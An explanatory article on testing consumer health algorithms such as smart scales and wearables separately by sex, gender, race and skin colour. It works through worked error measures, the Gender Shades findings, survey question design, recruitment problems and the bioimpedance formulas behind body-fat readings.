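# Testing Consumer Health Algorithms Separately by Sex, Gender and Race

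## What is disaggregated evaluation, and what does an average hide?

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring an algorithm's performance separately for each group of people and reporting those results alongside the overall result. Consumer health algorithms in smart scales, watches, phone scanners and apps turn sensor readings or typed answers into estimates of body fat, heart rate, calories burned or disease risk. Manufacturers and researchers usually publish each estimate's accuracy as one average over everyone they tested. A subgroup is the people in a test who share a recorded characteristic, such as sex or race. People in an intersectional subgroup, such as Black women, share two or more such characteristics.

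In an invented example, a company tests a smart scale that estimates body fat. Four women and four men stand on it, and each then has a DXA (dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry) scan, a low-dose X-ray that researchers commonly use as the more trusted measurement.

| Person | Body fat by DXA (%) | Body fat on the scale (%) | Scale minus DXA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 32 | 36 | +4 |
| Woman 2 | 40 | 42 | +2 |
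| Woman 3 | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| Woman 4 | 20 | 21 | +1 |
| Man 1 | 32 | 28 | −4 |
| Man 2 | 20 | 19 | −1 |
| Man 3 | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| Man 4 | 40 | 38 | −2 |

In the last column, the women's errors add up to +12 and the men's to −10. The total is +2, which averages to +0.25 across the eight people. The company could truthfully advertise a scale that is off by a quarter of a percentage point on average. But the scale averages 3 points too high for the women (12 ÷ 4) and 2.5 points too low for the men (−10 ÷ 4), and none of the eight got a reading within half a point of the scan.

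The average also depends on how many women and men took part. With six women and two men, and the same average error in each sex, the company would have calculated an average error of (6 × 3 − 2 × 2.5) ÷ 8, or about +1.6 points, for the same scale.

### From sensor to displayed number

A smart scale estimates body fat using bioelectrical impedance analysis (BIA). *This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender* (Albert and Delano, 2021) describes the steps. Two electrodes under the feet send a small current through the body, and two more measure the resulting voltage. Water conducts the current, so the scale can use the body's resistance and the person's height to estimate how much water the body holds. Water makes up roughly 73% of fat-free mass (everything in the body that is not fat), so the scale can then estimate fat-free mass and subtract it from body weight to get fat mass.

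This reasoning treats the body as a uniform cylinder, which it isn't. Developers therefore calculate the displayed percentage with a regression equation, a formula that combines resistance, height, weight and often age and sex. They choose its coefficients so that the results match those of a reference method as closely as possible in one particular group of people.

Errors can enter at any link in this chain, so a tester has to decide which part to test. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, point out that testing the whole system, rather than a single component, makes it easier to find the differences that will reach users but harder to find their cause. Outsiders often have to test the whole system because they can see only its inputs and outputs. Barocas and colleagues also warn that face-identification software can identify only faces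 that another program has already detected, so a test that uses only detected faces misses everyone whom the detector failed. A watch test that discards every moment when the watch showed no heart rate would have the same flaw.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with a reference method, which has errors of its own. Albert and Delano note that two common references for body fat, underwater weighing and air displacement (which measures a person's volume in a sealed chamber), both assume a density for fat-free mass. That density varies with age, sex and ethnicity. DXA avoids this assumption but underestimates fat compared with CT scans. If a reference errs by a different amount in women and men, some of the apparent difference in the scale's accuracy between the sexes comes from the reference.

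The population average, the subgroup result and the individual error are different quantities. In the invented test, the population average is +0.25 points, which describes no one in the test. The result for women is +3, which is closer to what a woman can expect, though the four women's individual errors range from +1 to +5. A buyer would most like to know their individual error, but cannot find it out without a DXA scan. Albert and Delano observe that developers fit these equations to a population, and that most studies never examine how accurate the result is for a single person.

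### The basic measures

For the eight people, the usual measures come out as follows. Errors are in percentage points of body fat unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias (scale minus DXA) | +0.25 | +3.0 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval of the mean bias | −2.5 to +3.0 | +0.1 to +5.9 | −4.6 to −0.4 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.75 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
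| Limits of agreement | −6.2 to +6.7 | −0.6 to +6.6 | −5.0 to 0.0 |
| Sensitivity of a 30% warning | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Specificity of a 30% warning | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

*Mean bias* is the average of the signed differences. It detects consistent overestimation or underestimation, but it is the measure that can be misleading when positive and negative differences cancel out.

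*Mean absolute error* ignores the signs when averaging: (4 + 2 + 5 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 3 + 2) ÷ 8 = 2.75. The errors no longer cancel, so the company could not claim an average error of a quarter of a point. But this measure doesn't show whether the readings are too high or too low, and a reader who saw only the two groups' averages, 3.0 and 2.5, would conclude that the scale works much the same for women and men.

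*Mean absolute percentage error* divides each absolute error by that person's reference value before averaging. An error of 4 points on a true 32% counts as 12.5%. The same error therefore counts for more when the true value is small. The 3-point error of the man with 15% body fat counts as 20%, but would count as only 7.5% in someone with 40%. In this example the measure is identical for women and men, so a subgroup report that gave only this measure would show no difference between them.

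*Limits of agreement* are the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, a range that should hold about 95% of individual differences if they follow a bell curve. The women's four errors differ from their mean of +3 by +1, −1, +2 and −2. The squares of these deviations add up to 10. Dividing by three (one less than the number of women) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.83, and 1.96 times that is 3.6. The limits are therefore −0.6 and +6.6. The pooled limits extend further in both directions because they include the gap between the sexes. A man who read them would think the scale might well overstate his fat by 6 points, although it never overstated any man's fat in this test.

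A *confidence interval* gives the values of the average that are reasonably compatible with the data. It is easy to confuse with limits of agreement, which concern the next person's error. A confidence interval keeps narrowing as more people take part, whereas limits of agreement settle at a fixed width. The intervals in the table are wide because each group has only four people, far too few for a real test.

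The remaining measures suit devices that sort people into two classes. Suppose the scale shows a warning whenever it reads 30% or more, and 30% or more by DXA counts as having the condition. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who get the warning, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who don't. Both are 75% overall, but the scale's errors, which did not show up in the mean bias, lead to a different kind of mistake for each sex. The only false alarm is for a woman (25% by DXA, 30% on the scale), and the only missed case is a man (32% by DXA, 28% on the scale).

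*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the device gives a higher reading to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four people here have the condition and four do not, which makes 16 pairs, and the scale orders 15 of them correctly. The pair it gets wrong is that same man and that same woman. Within each sex the ordering is perfect, so both subgroups score 1.0. AUROC measures only the ranking, which can be perfect within each group even when a shared cut-off is wrong for both. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that some devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market had a high AUROC but a very low sensitivity or specificity.

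Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, give a formal definition of disaggregated evaluation that covers most of these measures. A tester computes a score m for each person from the true outcome Y and the device's output R, then compares the average score within group a, written E[m(Y, R) | A = a], with the average over everyone, E[m(Y, R)]. The overall average must lie between those of the best and worst groups. AUROC is not an average of this kind because it compares pairs of people, so the pooled 0.94 can fall below both groups' 1.0.

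### How much an average can conceal

In an extreme example from Barocas and colleagues, a test contains 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. The system is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B, but its overall accuracy is still 90%.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) generalize this to a lower bound on any group's result in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*. If a group makes up a share x of the test data, the overall result S is x times the group's result plus (1 − x) times everyone else's. For a given S, the group's result is lowest when everyone else's is 100%, and then it equals 1 − (1 − S) ÷ x. With S = 0.9 and x = 0.1, that is zero, as in the example from Barocas and colleagues.

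Walston and colleagues applied the formula to a commercial program that reads chest X-rays. Its sensitivity averaged 84% across the published studies, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. The bound is 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.47, or 66%. For a group with a 14% share, the typical share of Asian patients in the datasets they reviewed, an overall 84% is compatible with a sensitivity of zero. (Strictly, for sensitivity the share should be a share of the people who have the disease. Walston and colleagues used the share of all patients.)

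These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that the program misses a third of sick women. But the bound shows how little a good average guarantees to a small group. Signed errors such as mean bias have no such bound, because large errors in opposite directions can always offset each other.

### History

Researchers in medicine and engineering used disaggregated evaluation before those in computing did. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) recall in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that drug trials with only male participants had led to overdosing in women, and that the FDA in 1998 required clinical trial results by age, race and gender. Car-safety testers began using dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In computing, researchers have compared face-recognition accuracy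 across groups since the early 2000s, at first mostly by pose, lighting, race, gender and age.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made disaggregated evaluation famous, also used faces. It tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru judged existing photo collections unsuitable because most of the people in them had lighter skin, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels.

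| Program | Accuracy, everyone | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by gender and skin type at once revealed a higher error rate than either split did alone. Microsoft's program erred on 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but on 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Because poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained this, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the members' skin types varied widely. Every error that Microsoft's program made there was on a darker-skinned woman.

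Their figures also show how much the mix of people in a test can raise a product's score. In Adience, one of the older collections, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. If Microsoft's program had kept its error rates of 0.7% on lighter faces and 12.9% on darker ones, it would have scored about 97.6% on a test with that mix, compared with the 93.7% it got.

Barocas and colleagues credit *Gender Shades* with prompting the three companies to work on the disparities, and one of them to announce later that it would stop developing face-based systems.

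At a conference in January 2019, Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, proposed that such results come with the product rather than from an outsider years later. Their model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a released model and gives its intended use, its error rates for each group and each combination of groups, and confidence intervals where possible. Their sample card covers a program that detects smiles. The program missed a larger share of men's smiles than of women's, and when it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong far more often than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card can be trusted only as much as whoever writes it.

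By 2021, researchers had turned to how to run such an evaluation well. Barocas and colleagues discuss choices such as who conducts the test, whether it takes place in a laboratory or in ordinary use, and whether it aims to confirm a specific hypothesis or to explore. A confirmatory test has to account for everything else that could affect performance, such as lighting or behaviour, and few do. Barocas and colleagues regard most of the well-known evaluations as exploratory.

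In the same month, Albert and Delano extended the demand to consumer body-composition devices, after trying a smart scale whose two gender settings included no option for a nonbinary user. They recommended that manufacturers and researchers "analyze results for sub-groups and at the individual level". Analyzing individual results goes further than *Gender Shades* or model cards had. It might matter to a woman whose reading on the invented scale is 5 points too high, who would get little help from learning that the average error for women is 3 points.

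### How common the practice had become by 2025

Disaggregated evaluation had become routine among researchers who study fairness in machine learning. Pfohl and colleagues write of its "ubiquity" and are concerned that people read too much into the results. The practice remained unusual among those who build and sell health devices.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared up to July 2023. They found separate performance figures for subgroups in 60 of them (8.7%). Of those, 49 gave results by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. The share with any subgroup figures rose from 2.5% of devices before 2021 to 19.3% from 2021 on. Windecker and colleagues found higher shares, but they used a looser criterion and left out devices with no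 reported clinical study. Among the 505 devices with a clinical study, 28.7% had some information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups.

Journal articles give less reason to expect a steady rise in the reporting of subgroup results. Walston and colleagues found such results in 83 of 545 published validation studies of commercial radiology software, and later studies were not clearly more likely to include them. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 prominent papers on predicting heart disease or COVID-19 and found none that evaluated a fairness metric, a measure that compares a model's behaviour across groups.

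Most of the FDA-cleared devices in these counts are hospital tools, over three quarters of them in radiology. The nearest equivalent for consumer technology is *(Un)fair devices* by Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2023). Their updated review covers a leading journal on mobile and wearable computing from 2018 to 2025. In that time, 89 papers, about 5% of the journal's output, measured bias or a difference in performance between groups. Only about one paper in ten mentioned the participants' race. Yfantidou and colleagues also point to an Apple white paper on the Apple Watch's estimate of cardio fitness that gave overall results with no breakdown by demographic group.

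Existing data often couldn't be split by group. *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies* (Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues, 2026) covers 186 studies that checked consumer wearables' optical readings, such as pulse rate and blood oxygen, against a reference method. The median study had 30 participants. Of the studies, 96% reported participants' sex, but only 19% reported skin type. Among those that reported skin type, the median share of participants with the two darkest types was zero.

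## How are sex, gender and race recorded, and who is recruited?

Researchers can report a device's accuracy for a group only if they recorded who belonged to it and recruited enough of its members. Before anyone uses the device, they decide, in order, which claim to test, who the device is for, which groups to compare, what to ask participants, how many people to recruit from each group, and which reference method to use.

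### The claim, the users and the groups

Suppose the company with the invented smart scale plans a proper test. It needs a more specific claim than "accurate body fat readings", such as that the scale's average error against DXA is under 2 percentage points in adults who stand on it barefoot before breakfast. A claim about change over time would need a different study, with at least two scans per person some months apart. Withings, whose scale Albert and Delano tried, argues that people should use its scales to follow trends rather than for the exact value, which a study with one scan per person can't check.

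The claim determines the intended users, so a company that sells the scale to all adults should test all kinds of adults or justify leaving some out. Cho, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Demographic Imbalances Resulting From the Bring-Your-Own-Device Study Design*, accept that a lopsided sample does no harm if the disease shows up in the same way in every group and the device works equally well for everyone. But they want researchers who rely on this exception to show that both conditions hold, which they think is often harder than recruiting a balanced sample. A subgroup test can't rely on the exception, because its purpose is to find out whether the device works equally well for everyone.

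The company should then write down which groups it will compare, including any intersectional ones, before it sees the readings. Otherwise it can choose whichever split looks best, and some differences will turn up by chance. *Sex and Gender Equity in Research* (Heidari, Babor and colleagues, 2016) cites an orthopaedics journal that asks authors to disclose when they added a sex or gender analysis afterwards, and to tell readers to interpret it cautiously.

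### Sex and gender

An answer of "male" or "female" can refer to several facts about a person. The US National Academies' report *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) defines sex as a cluster of bodily traits: genitals, gonads, chromosomes, hormones and secondary characteristics. Some of these traits can change during a person's life, and people whose traits don't all correspond to a single sex are intersex. Gender covers a person's identity, how they express it and what others expect of them. A transgender person's gender differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, while a cisgender person's gender corresponds to it. Nonbinary people have a gender other than man or woman.

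For a body-composition test, four of these facts are worth recording separately. The participants below are invented.

| Participant | Sex assigned at birth | Current gender | Hormones | Setting on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Female | Female | Takes none | Female |
| B | Female | Male | Takes testosterone | Male |
| C | Female | Male | Takes none | Male |
| D | Female | Nonbinary | Takes testosterone | Female |

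If a tester asks only about sex assigned at birth, all four people go in one row. Asking only about current gender puts B and C together, although B takes testosterone, which tends to increase muscle and lower the percentage of body fat. Neither question tells the tester which setting the scale used to convert each person's resistance into a percentage. So if D's reading is badly wrong, the tester can't tell whether the other setting would have given D a better one.

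The setting may not match any of the other three columns. In the Withings app, Albert and Delano found a setting labelled "gender" that offered two pictures, one of a person in a skirt and one of a person in trousers. A user could reasonably answer based on their identity, their sex at birth or their hormones.

#### The two-step question

The National Academies recommend a pair of questions. The first is "What sex were you assigned at birth, on your original birth certificate?", with the answers female and male. The second is "What is your current gender?", with the answers female, male, transgender and "I use a different term", with a space to write in the term. Respondents who have said they are American Indian or Alaska Native also see the option Two-Spirit, an umbrella term for genders specific to Indigenous cultures. People can decline to answer either question.

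Researchers then compare the two answers. Someone who answers female and then male is a transgender man, and someone who answers female twice is a cisgender woman. Researchers find more people this way than by asking directly whether someone is transgender, because some people whose gender has changed don't call themselves transgender.

The National Academies also list weaknesses. Respondents can mark only one gender, though a transgender woman could truthfully mark either "female" or "transgender". Nonbinary people have to write in their answers, which someone then has to sort into groups. The US Census Bureau offered "Nonbinary" as an answer when it tested a two-step question in 2024, according to the politics site Good Authority. Some transgender people also find a question about their birth certificate intrusive.

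Intersex status needs a separate question. The National Academies advise against adding "intersex" as a third answer to a male/female question, because most intersex people were assigned female or male at birth and can truthfully give that answer.

Neither step covers hormones. Researchers can ask participants about medication or measure hormone levels in blood, and Albert and Delano cite design guidance that recommends measuring such things rather than inferring them from gender. This information would also be useful for cisgender participants, since oestrogen falls at menopause. But a list of who takes which hormones can reveal who is transgender. One of the National Academies' principles is to collect only what a specific goal requires, so a company with no plan to analyze hormone status shouldn't ask about it.

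#### Reporting sex and gender

The SAGER guidelines (Sex and Gender Equity in Research) cover how researchers report a finished study. A panel of 13 experts from nine countries drew them up for the European Association of Science Editors. In the guidelines, Heidari and colleagues ask authors not to confuse the words "sex" and "gender" and to state how they determined sex, whether by self-report, examination, genetic test or another method. Authors should give results separately by sex and gender where appropriate, whether or not they found a difference, and explain why if they did no such analysis. For devices, they should say whether people of all genders will use the product and whether it was tested with the user's gender in mind.

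The SAGER guidelines had few existing journal policies to build on. In the panel's survey of 716 editors, scientists and others in publishing, an average of 7% said their journal had any policy on sex or gender. The *SAGER guidelines checklist*, as one journal publishes it, requires table rows for male, female and other categories "if collected", so a study whose form offered only two options still meets the requirement with two rows.

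Many studies don't clearly distinguish sex from gender. Authors may write that participants "self-reported gender" and then label the rows of a table "male" and "female". A reader can't tell whether the form asked about gender identity or sex assigned at birth, which row includes transgender participants, or whether nonbinary people chose one of the two options, skipped the question or didn't take part. In one published formula for fat-free mass that Albert and Delano reproduce, the variable is called "sex" but its values are "men" and "women". They found no study behind such formulas that explained which characteristics the researchers had used to determine a participant's sex. Some of these studies had thousands of participants, so transgender people very probably took part, and nobody can now tell how the researchers classified them. Cho and colleagues write about gender imbalances in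 their article, but the appendix with the figures lists sex.

US government surveys are no longer a model for such questions. The Census Project's *LGBTQ Data at the Census Bureau* (2026) explains that a 2025 executive order directs agencies to record sex only as male or female and to stop collecting information on gender identity. The Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026) counted about 360 federal data collections that had dropped at least one question on these subjects within a year, including 338 that had dropped a question on gender identity. Some of the removals were from government-funded research studies. A company running its own test can still ask, but it will have fewer national figures to compare its sample with.

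### Race and ethnicity

Researchers usually ask participants to choose their own race or ethnicity from a list. This records how people see themselves and is better than having staff guess, but the result still depends on which options the list includes.

In the United States, most lists of race and ethnicity categories derive from the standard of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal statistics. The 1997 version has one question on whether the person is Hispanic or Latino and another with five races: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, and White. Many Hispanic, Middle Eastern and North African people didn't recognize themselves in these races and ticked "some other race" where a survey offered it. OMB (2024) therefore merged the questions into one, "What is your race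 and/or ethnicity?" (Michigan Public, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, 2026). It has seven main categories: the five races, "Hispanic or Latino", and the new "Middle Eastern or North African".

In late 2026 both versions are in use. OMB (2025) first postponed parts of the timetable but stated that the new standard remained in effect. OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 28, 2027 to submit their adoption plans. The final compliance deadline is September 28, 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. But the Census Bureau decided in May 2026 to keep the 1997 categories in the 2027 round of its large annual survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). A tester who writes that participants chose from "the federal categories"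 therefore needs to say which version they used.

Some federal data may no longer include race. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed restricting demographic questions in the decennial census, arguing that "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" should not distort the count (*Decennial Census of the Population of Americans*, 2026). The public had until November 2 to comment, and the Bureau must tell Congress by April 1, 2027 which topics the 2030 census will cover, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that agencies have begun deleting race and ethnicity questions from other data collections.

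This affects device testers because they use government figures to judge whether a sample resembles the population. Those figures can still be imprecise. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian and colleagues, 2026) estimates between 3.1 and 5.2 million for 2024, depending on whether people are counted by ancestry, race or other answers. With a US population of about 340 million, a representative sample of 1,000 would include about 9 people from this group at the low estimate and 15 at the high one.

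#### What race stands in for

Race is a proxy variable, meaning that it is recorded in place of causes nobody measured. For body composition, Albert and Delano mention diet, environment, limb length and body size among the things that may differ between racial and ethnic groups. Some of these are easy to measure directly. For example, a tester who suspects that leg length affects a scale's readings can measure everyone's legs with a tape measure.

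In a 2024 report on race and ethnicity in biomedical research, the National Academies similarly advised researchers to consider at each stage whether they need race at all and to identify the underlying factor that interests them. They also advised researchers to measure that factor where possible and to explain how they obtained and grouped the categories. Device testers still have a reason to record race, because a company that doesn't yet know the cause of an error needs the category to find out whom it affects.

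#### "Other" and "minority"

Researchers who merge racial groups because they are small can miss an error that affects only one of them. The sample in *Variability of temperature measurements recorded by a wearable device by biological sex* included 62,653 wearers, of whom 50,012 were White, 2,700 had no recorded race, and 9,941 were in nine other categories. If those nine categories were merged into one "minority" group, a third of the group would be Asian and only 85 people in it would be Native American. If the device read a full degree too high for each of those 85 and was exactly right for everyone else in the group, the group's average error would be less than a hundredth of a degree.

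The study kept its categories separate, but one of them, "ethnic other", has 2,232 people, more than its Black, African, Middle Eastern, Native American and Native Hawaiian wearers combined. Readers could not tell whom a result for this group would apply to. The choice of standard can also merge groups. The 602 Middle Eastern wearers would have counted as White under the 1997 US categories.

Researchers can avoid most of this by publishing the number of people and the result for each original category, with confidence intervals, which will be wide for small groups. Readers can then calculate a merged figure if they want one, but they couldn't recover the separate results if only the merged figure were published. Very small groups need care because a reader might recognize the only person in one.

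### Skin colour

Race is a poor substitute for skin colour, which matters for devices that shine light into the skin to read the pulse or blood oxygen. Two people who describe themselves as Black, or as Hispanic, can differ widely in skin colour. Testers have three common ways to record it.

| Measure | How testers obtain it | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick scale | Ask how easily the skin burns and tans, or judge by eye | Types I to VI | Concerns the reaction to sunlight; few steps for darker skin |
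| Monk scale | Match the skin to colour swatches | Shades 1 to 10 | Depends on the lighting and on who does the matching |
| Individual typology angle | Hold a colour meter against the skin | An angle in degrees | Ignores redness; varies with the place on the body |

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in the 1970s to choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disease. It first covered only white skin, and dermatologists later added types V and VI for brown and black skin. *Gender Shades* used his scale to label skin type. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the ten-shade scale that Google released in 2022, which has more shades for darker skin than Fitzpatrick's.

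The individual typology angle needs no human judgement of colour. The meter gives a lightness L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and a value b* that rises as the colour becomes yellower. The angle is

arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180 ÷ π.

For a person with L* = 65 and b* = 15, the fraction is 1 and the angle is 45°. For a person with L* = 40 and the same b*, the fraction is −0.67 and the angle is about −34°. Researchers commonly call skin above 55° very light and skin below −30° dark, so the first person has light skin and the second has dark skin. Because the angle is continuous, a tester can plot each person's error against it without dividing people into groups. For a watch, the tester should measure the skin on the wrist, under the sensor, because the inner arm is often paler.

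Asking about race is still useful when testers measure skin colour with a meter. Cho and colleagues point out that optical oxygen sensors may fail in people with darker skin and in people with sickle cell trait, an inherited variant of the gene for haemoglobin. Both are common in Black populations, but they are unrelated. A tester who recorded only race might find a difference and not know which of the two caused it, and one who recorded only skin colour could miss the effect of sickle cell trait.

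Smart scales, by contrast, pass a current through the body, and skin pigment has no obvious effect on that current. A tester would do better to measure height, limb length and waist size.

### Who takes part

Well-worded questions are of little use if nearly everyone gives the same answers. The cheapest way to gather data from wearables is to invite people who already own one, a design called "bring your own device". Cho and colleagues collected 15 such studies. Four did not report race or ethnicity, and none of the other 11 had participants who matched the make-up of the US population. Cho and colleagues did not search systematically, so they may have missed studies with more representative participants.

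All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, deliberately recruits people whom medical research has neglected, and they made up more than 80% of its participants. But the requirement to own a Fitbit removed most of this diversity from the programme's Fitbit data. Among participants who shared data from their own Fitbit, 70% were White and not Hispanic, 4% were Black and 3% were Asian.

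Wearable owners tend to be younger, healthier and better educated than other people. Recruitment narrows the group further, because an owner also has to hear of the study, trust the people who run it and agree to hand over months of data.

Cho and colleagues had the same problem in CovIdentify, their own study of whether wearables could detect COVID-19. It opened in April 2020, and the team soon found that Black and Hispanic people, whom the pandemic had hit hardest, were the least represented. They worked with community and faith leaders in Durham, North Carolina, translated the website into four more languages and recruited a liaison to the Latino community. They applied for nearly 30 grants, won three, and gave away 250 devices, some of them at food and medicine distributions. They report that within four months, representation had risen by 250% for Black participants and 49% for Hispanic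 participants.

Those are relative increases. A rise of 250% turns 20 people into 70, which may still be a small part of a large study, and participants still needed a smartphone. But the result suggests that the original imbalance was partly due to how the team recruited, and that a team can correct an imbalance midway if it monitors enrollment.

#### Large samples with tiny groups

A large sample alone doesn't solve the problem. *Variability of temperature measurements recorded by a wearable device by biological sex* had about two thousand times as many wearers as the median validation study of wearables. The right-hand column shows a subset that the researchers balanced by sex and age. It has 300 women and 300 men, with 100 people from each decade of age between 20 and 79.

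| Recorded as | All wearers | Share of all | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 62,653 | 100% | 600 |
| White | 50,012 | 79.8% | 511 |
| Asian | 3,292 | 5.3% | 18 |
| Black | 882 | 1.4% | 6 |
| Native American | 85 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Sex "other" | 55 | 0.1% | 0 |

Balancing the sample by sex and age did not make it more racially diverse. The White share rose to 85%, and 6 Black people remained. The sample included no Native Americans, which is unsurprising because there were only 85 among the 62,653 wearers, and a random draw of 600 would include fewer than one on average. The 55 people with sex "other" were left out because the researchers filled all 600 places with women and men.

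It is also unclear who the 55 are. They might be intersex, nonbinary or people who preferred not to answer. The table has rows for missing race and for people who skipped the question on Hispanic ethnicity, but none for missing sex, and the three sex categories total exactly 62,653. The National Academies' objection to a third box applies here, because even a large group of "others" would have been hard to learn from.

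#### Quotas

In quota sampling, researchers decide in advance how many people they want from each group and keep recruiting until they have them. The US study Shape Up! Adults, which compared body-composition devices, recruited across categories of sex, age, ethnicity and body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres).

For the invented scale, two sexes, three age bands, four BMI bands and five ethnic groups make 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 combinations. Ten people in each would require 1,200 participants, including 240 from each ethnic group. The temperature study had fifty times as many participants, but its Native American group was a third the size of each of these ethnic groups. The company could recruit fewer people by setting a separate quota for each characteristic, but then all its older participants might be slim White women.

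Some quotas may be hard to fill, such as those for slim older men or very heavy young women, and ten volunteers from a university town may not resemble others in their category. Quotas also guarantee places only for the groups named in the plan. If the plan lists only two sexes, nonbinary people have no guaranteed places, however many people the company recruits.

Quotas also shift the unweighted average, because they change the mix of people. If the scale reads 3 points too high only in a group that makes up 1% of buyers but half the sample, the mean bias will be +1.5 points in the sample and +0.03 among buyers. To correct for this, the company has to weight each group's result by the group's share of its customers or of the population, which again requires someone to have counted the groups.

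### The reference method

Finally, researchers choose a reference measurement to compare the device with. All participants should have the same one under the same conditions, or a difference between groups may come from the procedure. The reference also limits who can take part. DXA tables have a maximum weight, and researchers normally exclude pregnant women because the scan uses X-rays. The test would then not support a claim that the scale works for "all adults".

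The recorded category can also affect the reference value. Underwater weighing and air displacement both rely on an assumed density of fat-free mass. If the tester chooses that density by the participant's recorded sex or race, the box the participant ticked changes the body fat value that the test treats as true. For participant B in the first table, a different box could change the reading on the scale, the reference value, or both. DXA needs no such density, so it is the better choice in a test that includes transgender people.

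Every reference method has the recruitment problem too. Albert and Delano note that researchers have tested most of these methods primarily on White people. The only complete check on a body-composition method is to analyze cadavers chemically, and the result holds only for people who resemble those cadavers.

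## How does a smart scale use a person's sex, and what if neither setting fits?

A smart scale uses a person's sex to estimate body fat because the body's electrical resistance alone is not enough. The software also relies on averages from people whom the developers had also measured by a more trusted method, and those averages differ between women and men. Changing only the sex setting can shift the same person's body fat reading by several percentage points.

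### From resistance to body fat

The calculation starts from the resistance of a cylinder. A long, thin cylinder resists a current more than a short, wide one made of the same material:

R = ρL ÷ A

Here R is the resistance, L the length and A the cross-sectional area. The Greek letter ρ (rho) is the material's resistivity, meaning how strongly it opposes a current whatever its shape. (Albert and Delano's text calls ρ conductivity, which is the inverse.) Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by L brings in the volume V, because V = L × A:

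R = ρL² ÷ V, and therefore V = ρL² ÷ R

Fat barely conducts electricity, so developers treat V as the volume of water in the body and use the person's height for L. If two people are the same height, the one with the lower resistance holds more water.

Suppose this gives 36.5 litres of water for someone who weighs 70 kg. Khalil, Mohktar and Ibrahim (2014), in *The Theory and Fundamentals of Bioimpedance Analysis in Clinical Status Monitoring*, put water at 73% of fat-free mass. The water weighs about 36.5 kg, so fat-free mass is 36.5 ÷ 0.73, or 50 kg. The other 20 kg is fat, which is 28.6% of body weight.

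Each step depends on an assumption that is only roughly true. The body isn't a uniform cylinder, since the arms and legs are much thinner than the trunk. Because thin parts contribute most of the resistance, a whole-body measurement mainly reflects the limbs. Khalil and colleagues note that it poorly predicts the water in the trunk, even though the trunk makes up about half of body mass. They cite a correction factor of 4.3 for body shape, but other researchers calculated it from average limb and trunk measurements, so it too assumes average proportions. On a scale with electrodes only under the feet, the current mostly goes up one leg and down the other, so the arms and chest hardly affect the result.

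The water content of fat-free mass also varies. If it were 75% in the person above, their true body fat would be 30.5%, and if it were 71%, it would be 26.6%. The scale would display 28.6% in both cases.

Finally, converting a volume to a weight requires a fixed density. Albert and Delano treat the 73% as a share of volume, so in their version the developer has to assume one density for all fat-free mass, including bone and muscle.

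### What the sex setting changes

Because these assumptions are only roughly true, developers use a regression equation fitted to a reference method. Albert and Delano reproduce one that Ursula Kyle and colleagues published in 2001, with DXA as the reference:

fat-free mass = −4.104 + 0.518 × height² ÷ resistance + 0.231 × weight + 0.130 × reactance + 4.229 if male

Height is in centimetres, weight and fat-free mass in kilograms, and resistance and reactance in ohms. Height² ÷ resistance comes from the cylinder formula. Reactance is the part of the body's opposition to the current that comes from cell membranes, which briefly store electric charge.

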